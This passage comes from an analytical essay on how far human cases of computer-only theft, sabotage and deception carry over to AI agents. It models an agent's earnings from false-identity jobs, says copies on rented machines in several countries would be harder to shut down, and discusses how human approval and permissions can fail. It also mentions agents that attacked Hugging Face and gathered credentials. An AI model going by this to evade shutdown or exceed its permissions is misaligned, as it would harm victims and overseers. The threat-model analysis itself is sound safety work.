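Actors who had only computers could usually pay someone else to do physical tasks, and the cost was small compared with the salary they earned or the damage they did. Physical tasks became a real barrier when the work was violent or skilled and the actor couldn't check the result.

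Identity checks have worked in much the same way, stopping particular applications but not the whole business. They probably stop many more people who give up and so never appear in court records.

Whether actors can turn money into usable resources depends on who else has to cooperate. Banks and stablecoin issuers could block transfers outright, while thieves holding bitcoin or ether lost mostly time and fees.

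A lack of specialist knowledge has stopped more sabotage than any other obstacle on the list, and it delayed the attacks it didn't stop. Maschmeyer estimates that after Sandworm found a way into the software that displays a power company's controls, it needed another 14 months to learn how to use them. Theft requires less specialist knowledge, which is one reason the thefts are so much larger than the sabotage.

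Repair can make an attack pointless if the attacker has a deadline, as happened before Ukraine's 2014 election. An attacker without a deadline still causes hours or days of damage, and the victim pays for the repairs. Broken compressors and transformers take longer to replace than erased files take to restore, so repair is least effective against attackers who have overcome the previous obstacle.

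Arrest has stopped actors who lived where the police could reach them, including Ulbricht, Rimasauskas and Earl. Criminal charges have done less to stop people protected by a state. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks, but their unit, Sandworm, was opening circuit breakers in Ukraine again two years later.

The inability to hold territory is the only obstacle that nobody in these cases overcame. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, it used unmarked soldiers and local organizers, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed. Many goals don't require land, as Nakamoto's bitcoins and Silk Road's sales show. But every server stands on land that some government controls. In July 2013 police in Iceland copied the server that ran Silk Road, apparently without Ulbricht ever noticing, and gave the copy to the FBI. Agents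 arrested him more than two months later.

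## How far do the human cases carry over to AI agents?

The known cases of theft, sabotage and deception by computer became famous because they were large, strange or frightening, so they are not a random sample. The Binance theft shows that people at computers can steal $6.3 billion, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how likely the next group is to succeed.

### Missing failures, missing successes and a state

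To work out how often something succeeds, we need to know how many times it was tried. TRM Labs attributes 100 cryptocurrency thefts to North Korea since 2017, but that count doesn't include failed attempts. The success rate would be one in ten if North Korean hackers made 1,000 attempts in that time, and one in a thousand if they made 100,000.

The record also omits successes that nobody noticed, which biases it in the other direction. A billion-dollar theft is hard to miss, but an employee with a false identity who does his job well may never attract suspicion. The backdoor in XZ was found only by luck, and someone like "Jia Tan" could be maintaining another program today. The record is therefore probably most complete for big thefts and blackouts and least complete for quiet control over organizations, where computer-only actors may have done better than the known cases suggest.

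The biggest thieves are also very unusual people. TRM Labs attributes 85 percent of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide in 2026 to North Korea, up from 7 percent in 2020. All other thieves took only about $1.3 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *Kim Jong Un's secret cyber army* says the state picks 150 to 200 children a year, some as young as 11, to study computer science, and years later chooses its hackers from the best of them. They also get plenty of practice. The group blamed for the Binance theft had taken $387 million from Bitget, another exchange, a month earlier, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026).

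North Korea also has people abroad who can deal with financial firms in person. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that the thieves had probably cashed out all of the Bybit money by September 2025, with help from brokers in Russia and Hong Kong. In Cambodia, a North Korean with close ties to North Korea's intelligence service regularly met an official of Huione Pay, a payment company that handled money from several other thefts. An AI agent might manage the theft, but it would not have colleagues like these to help turn the money into cash.

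### A few events cause most of the losses

Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, studied 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020, most of them in the United States. They had a loss figure for only 4,667, or about 3.5 percent. The median loss was $108,000, and 85 percent of losses were under $2 million. But the mean was $16.8 million, about 160 times the median. The largest 0.5 percent of losses, about 23 incidents, added up to roughly as much as all the others combined.

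The database draws on public sources such as news reports and regulators' files, and companies prefer to keep their losses quiet, so some are probably missing. It also includes losses that weren't attacks, such as those from lost laptops and software errors. About four in ten of the known losses involve the misuse or disclosure of personal information, and only six losses involve industrial controls. But deliberate attacks follow the same pattern. The 858 malicious data breaches had a median loss of $500,000 and a mean of $22 million.

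Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A simple example is the Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *X* is the size of a loss, *x₀* is the smallest loss counted, and *α* determines how quickly large losses become rare. If *α* is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million, for example, add as much as losses between $1 million and $10 million. Another huge loss can always raise the average, so it never settles. The mean is infinite whenever *α* is 1 or less.

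Researchers disagree about whether real losses are that extreme. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which uses the same database, concluded that they have no finite mean. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a finite mean in complaints to the Gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The difference may arise because people who report a crime to the local police have probably lost less than companies whose losses make the news. No real loss can be infinite, because there is only so much money to lose, so in practice the dispute is about how far to trust an average of past losses. The American data give good reason not to trust it much.

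All this favors an actor who can try many times. In Shevchenko and colleagues' data, 1.4 percent of losses exceeded $100 million, so a random sample of 100 losses would include at least one that large about three-quarters of the time. An attacker's odds per attempt are far worse, because the data leave out failed attempts and victims often lose much more than attackers gain. Still, an actor who makes thousands of attempts has some chance of a very large result, even though any single attempt will probably yield little or nothing.

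### Money per person per year

The human cases can give a rough starting point for estimating what an AI agent might take.

| Case | How the figure was reached | Money per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean remote workers | Monthly earnings of $3,500 to $10,000; FBI maximum of $300,000 a year | $42,000 to $300,000 |
| North Korean hackers, 2024 | $1.19 billion, divided among 8,400 or 1,000 people | $140,000 to $1.2 million |
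| North Korean hackers, January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion, divided among 8,400 or 1,000 people | $880,000 to $7.4 million |
| Evaldas Rimasauskas, 2013–2015 | Over $120 million in about two years; one person convicted | About $60 million, less if he shared it |

The remote workers' figures are the steadiest, averaging an estimated $120,000. The monthly range comes from 38 North, and the FBI's maximum comes from The Diplomat (2024). These are gross earnings, before the helpers and the state take their shares.

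The per-person figures for the hackers depend on a headcount that nobody outside North Korea knows. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in 2024 that about 8,400 people worked in the North's cyber operations, according to The Jerusalem Post, but many of them presumably spy or do support work. The figure of 1,000 thieves is a guess. The rise between 2024 and 2026 comes entirely from the Binance theft. Without it, the 2026 figure for 8,400 people falls from $880,000 to about $124,000, slightly less than in 2024. The per-person average therefore depends mainly on whether the period includes one very large theft.

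The table includes Rimasauskas as a warning against generalizing from famous cases. He took about 500 times as much per year as an average remote worker earns, but he is famous because he took so much. Predicting an agent's earnings from his case would therefore give far too high a figure.

For an agent, it makes sense to start from the remote workers' $120,000 and multiply:

$$T = V \times s \times n \times q$$

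*T* is the yearly total, *V* is what one person brings in, *s* is the agent's speed compared with a person's, *n* is the number of copies and *q* is its success rate compared with a person's.

| Speed | Copies | Relative success | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $120,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | $12,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | $120,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | $12 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | $120 million |
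| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | $1.2 billion |

Starting from $42,000 would cut the totals to about a third, and starting from $300,000 would multiply them by two and a half. The other three inputs (speed, number of copies and success rate) matter far more, and all of them are guesses. Ten times human speed is the low end of what Dario Amodei expects from future systems. A thousand copies is plausible, since about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has measured how often an agent would manage to hold a job under a false name.

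Simple multiplication is also too generous. Much of a remote worker's year goes to waiting for other people, and a faster agent can't make an employer schedule the interview sooner. If *w* is the share of the time spent waiting, the real gain from speed is

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If half the time is waiting, which is another guess, an agent that works ten times as fast gets through only 1.8 times as much work. An infinitely fast one would get through twice as much. An agent could fill the waiting time by applying for other jobs, but it would need more identities and laptops.

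With this correction, 100 copies at a tenth of human success bring in about $2.2 million a year instead of $12 million. If each copy costs $100 a day to run, which is another guess, the computing bill is $3.65 million and the operation loses money. At 0.4 of human success, it makes a profit of about $5 million. The 0.4 figure is close to the share of freelance projects on which the best agent matched a professional in November 2026, though holding a job for months is a different test. A plausible change in one guess therefore turns a loss into a profit. An agent that used someone else's computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face used OpenAI's, wouldn't have to pay the computing bill.

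The agent's lack of a body limits the scenario in the last row of the table. An operation that earned as much as 10,000 remote workers would need at least 10,000 company laptops plugged in somewhere. At fewer than five per home, as in the Texas searches of September 2026, the agent would need over 2,000 American homes, each with a person who might reveal the operation.

Theft has a different limit, which is the number of targets. Very few companies keep billions of dollars where a stolen key can move them, so a thousand copies of an agent can't each steal billions from an exchange like Binance. More copies would improve the chance of finding a weak target, but after the first theft, the other exchanges also check their own systems.

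### Where agents differ from people

The table lists the main differences and how each affects the obstacles that have held back human actors.

| How an agent differs | Obstacles it eases | Obstacles it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| It can run as many copies | Repair, because it can attack again while staff fix the damage; finding willing helpers | None directly |
| It works without rest | Delays in learning a system or answering recruits | None directly |
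| It has wide technical knowledge | Lack of specialist knowledge | None directly |
| It has no legal identity or body | Arrest of the agent itself, though not of its operator | Identity checks; turning money into usable resources; physical work |
| It depends on servers | None | Inability to hold territory |
| Its copies may share the same mistake | None | Specialist knowledge, when every copy is wrong in the same way |

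Technical knowledge may be an AI agent's most important advantage, because a lack of it has stopped so much sabotage. A model that has read the manuals could presumably learn one power company's control software in less than the 14 months Sandworm needed, and it already knows something about refrigeration, chlorine and breakers. But manuals don't describe how a particular plant differs from its drawings. Stuxnet's makers reportedly practiced on real equipment, which an agent would have trouble doing.

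Patience and the ability to make many attempts help most where a failed attempt has few consequences. Russia's recruiters on Telegram already write to many people for each one who agrees, and an agent could hold thousands of such conversations at once, at any hour and in any language. It could also pose as a helpful contributor to dozens of software projects simultaneously, as "Jia Tan" did with one.

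An AI agent's lack of a legal identity is a bigger handicap than it first seems. North Korean workers also use false names, but each of them has a body and a government's support. An AI agent has to find a person every time it needs a signature or a fingerprint. Some sellers check their buyers less. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that a North Korean buyer planned to use stablecoins to pay for an armored vehicle worth nearly $1 million. But he was experienced in buying for a state, and the coins' issuer could have frozen the payment.

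Because AI agents depend on servers, arrest matters less for them than for human hackers, and shutdown matters more. Police can't imprison a program, although the threat of prison may deter the person running it. A hacker can buy another laptop if police seize the first, but the UK AI Security Institute stopped all its agents within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. An agent with copies on rented machines in several countries would be harder to stop, because someone would first have to find them all.

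Shared mistakes can cancel much of the benefit of numbers. Suppose each attempt at a large theft has a one in a thousand chance of working. If 1,000 copies try and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If all the copies fail for the same reason, the probability stays at 0.1 percent. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because they run on the same model but face different targets, and one copy's discovery can help the rest, as happened at Hugging Face. Shared mistakes also help defenders, since a trick that exposes one copy will probably expose the others.

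Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, points out in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that shared flaws can also make accidents larger, because a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. If many of those agents could move money, they might all withdraw it at the same moment. This hasn't happened, and Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical. Human employees make mistakes at different times, which gives a bank some protection.

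### Permissions set the limit

Keyboard access can be enough to send $6 billion or it can be useless, depending on what the systems on the other end will accept. Even the Binance thieves were limited in this way. They reached only the exchange's hot wallets, which are online, while the vast majority of customers' coins were in offline cold wallets, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026). Binance had limited how much thieves could take long before the theft, when it decided how much to keep online.

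An agent's reach depends at first on its credentials and the networks it can connect to. Credentials determined what each of the Akhter brothers could do, and Edward Snowden had to work on site because he couldn't connect to the networks he needed from elsewhere. But these limits can change during an attack. The agents at Hugging Face collected new credentials as they went, so a list of an agent's initial permissions can understate what it can do a few days later.

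Spending limits work best when a machine enforces them. Jérôme Kerviel got past his team's limit by falsifying the records that his bank checked. The agent that ran the Stockholm café had a fixed budget, so it couldn't lose a million dollars no matter how much it ordered.

Whether someone can undo an action matters as much as whether the agent can take it. A company keeps most of the benefit of using an agent if it lets the agent act freely on things the company can restore and restricts the agent on things the company can't.

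Requiring a person's approval is the most obvious safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on what that person sees, as the Bybit theft showed. AsiaOne quotes Rafe Pilling, a researcher at the security company Sophos, as saying that North Korea's hackers are expert at working out how a company's systems and staff approve payments. Reviewing every action can also take too long. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would have needed about 49 hours. Stein suggests requiring a person's confirmation only for consequential steps, such as large transfers and legal registrations.

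### What people are letting agents do

Stein's study is the best public evidence on how these permissions are changing. It covers 177,436 tools for AI agents published between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A program called a server offers the agent one or more tools, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that only read information, those that help with reasoning and those that change something outside the agent.

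Tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads in 16 months. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41 to 50 percent. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million, so the number of people giving agents such tools grew much more than the percentages did.

Most of these tools do fairly ordinary things, such as editing files. Software and computing account for 67 percent of the tools and about 90 percent of server downloads. Even in high-stakes fields, the tools usually handle smaller tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the newer ones handle cryptocurrency, where there are fewer ways to reverse a mistake.

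The figures measure interest better than use. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent ever used it, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download records. The count also misses companies' private tools, which probably have some of the most powerful permissions. Human reviewers agreed with the model 81 percent of the time on whether a tool acts or only reads, and 72 percent on whether it is general-purpose. These errors are too small to explain the rise from 27 to 65 percent, but they make the smaller rise in general-purpose tools less certain.

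That smaller rise may still matter more. A company can judge and limit the risk of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency. A browser is harder to judge, because the same clicks can check the weather, download malicious software or pay an invoice. Companies seem cautious for now. In a survey Stein cites, 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene. But AI programming tools are also helping to write the tools that other agents use, although people still decide whether to install them. Stein found signs of such help in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

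Two invented cases show how much permissions matter. In the first, an agent runs on a laptop with no network connection. It can read and change files and show text to the person using the laptop, but it can't move money or write to a stranger. It could still do harm through that person, for example by altering the results of an engineering simulation, as the program fast16 did, so that someone builds a part that fails. Its power depends on what work from the laptop people use elsewhere and whether they check it.

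In the second case, the same model has an administrator's account at a company with 5,000 employees. It can read everyone's mail, reset passwords, create accounts for fictitious people and delete the records of these actions. If the company's payments, door locks and factory controls accept the same logins, it can reach those too. Like the agent on the laptop, it has no body, and it types no faster. Whether it could ruin the company would depend mostly on what the account can't control, such as backups on disconnected disks, relief valves that open at a set pressure, and a bank that phones a director before sending a large payment.
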